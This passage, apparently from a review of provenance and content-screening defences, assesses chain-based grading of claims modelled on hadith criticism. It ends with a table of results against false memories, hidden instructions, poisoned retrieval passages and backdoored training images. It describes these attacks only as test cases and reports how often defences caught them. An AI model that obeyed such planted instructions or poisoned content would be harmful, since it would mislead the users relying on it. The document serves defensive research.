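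| Narrator | Error rate | Grade the system gave |
|---|---|---|
| Newer extraction program | 1% | Reliable |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49 of 50 cases, weak in the other |
| Older extraction program | 18% | None |

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected narrator, or 29% of the claims tested. This mainly shows that the software follows its own rule. Given the error rates, 70% to 84% of the quarantined claims were probably correct.

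The system failed to grade the older extraction program, which was the narrator with the most errors. Raja explains that this program was used too rarely to provide enough evidence, especially as each subject needed its own grade. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the test, in which the software chose between the two extraction programs at random with equal probability. Too little evidence is still a plausible weakness, and hadith critics also had trouble with transmitters who had passed on only a few reports.

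The content critic was a bigger obstacle. It checked only for shared words and missing negatives, so for most claims it could not tell whether the content agreed. When it could not tell, claims with a fair chain went to review, and the system could use only 4.8% of all claims. None of those contained an introduced error, but a system that uses so few claims can easily avoid errors. A comparison method used 20% of the claims, and 15.1% of those contained errors. It was a weak comparison because it relied on confidence scores unrelated to the errors.

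Raja acknowledges these limits and does not claim that the system beats the alternative. Changing the rule for lowering a narrator's grade raised the share of usable claims to as much as 10%, but the system then recovered at most one of the four grades. A better content critic would probably help more, so even a method built around chains needs a good judge of content.

Raja tested corroboration separately. The software first checks that two chains do not share a narrator, a family of models or an original source. In this test, it raised the grade of a weak chain in all 104 cases where two physics textbooks by different authors made matching statements. The check would not detect an accepted mistake that both books repeated.

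### Scoring reports and narrators together

*Crowdsourced Information Authentication* (Ghriss, 2025), a workshop presentation, turns hadith criticism into a calculation on a graph, where narrators are points and a chain is a path through them. As in Raja's system, a path scores no higher than its least reliable narrator. Unlike Raja's system, it repeatedly updates the scores of reports and narrators based on each other. A report's score rises if its narrators are reliable, and a narrator's score rises if they pass on reports with high scores.

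The presentation uses a small invented example. Bob and Carol both transmit a saying about seeking knowledge even in China, and both have it from Ali, who has it from the Prophet. The narrators start with these scores: Ali 0.9, Bob 0.6 and Carol 0.5. Bob's path therefore scores 0.6 and Carol's 0.5. The two paths have three different links between them and share one, from the Prophet to Ali, so Carol's path counts for only two-thirds of its score:

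0.6 + (⅔ × 0.5) = 0.93

A further step keeps scores below 1:

0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.5) = 0.65

Carol also transmits a report from Ali that the Prophet used a compass for prayer. An expert gave it a content score of 0 because it is an anachronism. The calculation multiplies the chain's score by the content score, so the result is 0 however sound the chain is. Raja's system would send the same report to a person if its chain were sound.

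After many rounds, Carol has the lowest score, 0.10, as we would expect, and Ali and Bob each have 0.21. Ali's score falls from 0.9 even though Carol could have invented the report about the compass and attributed it to him. Bob also loses most of his score without having transmitted anything false. Hadith critics faced the same question of which transmitter to blame whenever they rejected a text.

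The discount for shared links is also too small. If Ali's score were only 0.2, each path would score 0.2, but the two together would score 0.33 before the last step. Two people repeating the same unreliable man would therefore count as partial corroboration. Ghriss has not tested the method on real reports and acknowledges that the scores may not converge under some settings.

### Results by kind of document

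None of these tests included accurate machine-written pages or documents with hidden signals, and only Han and colleagues tested training data. The table shows how each method handled the documents in its test.

| Test | Documents | Content screen | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karunanidhi | False memories | Caught none of 360 | Reduced them from 20% to 8.8% of retrieved memories |
| Karunanidhi | Hidden instructions | Caught 83.2% | Not tested |
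| Karunanidhi | Genuine evidence from untrusted sources | Not tested | Wrongly excluded all of it |
| Yingyan He | False passages about building rules | Table of values had no clear effect; answer check mostly refused to answer | Blocked every passage, but some claims got through in descriptions |
| Yingyan He | Genuine new amendment | Not tested | Blocked its passages, but its wording got through in descriptions |
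| Bin Munir and colleagues | False passages that repeat the question | Reduced successful attacks from 67% to 3% on one set of questions | Not tested |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | The same kind of passages, reworded | Reduced successful attacks from 45% to 15% | Not tested |
| Kumar and Sahaym | False passages without the telltale opening | Missed 76.3% | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | Altered training images | Found at least 480 of 500 on the smaller collection and about half on the larger one | Not tested |
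| Han and colleagues | Backdoor images | Reduced successful attacks from 90–94% to 13–46% | Not tested |
| Raja | Physics claims with introduced errors | Usually could not tell | Quarantined everything from the rejected model, but never graded the worst narrator |
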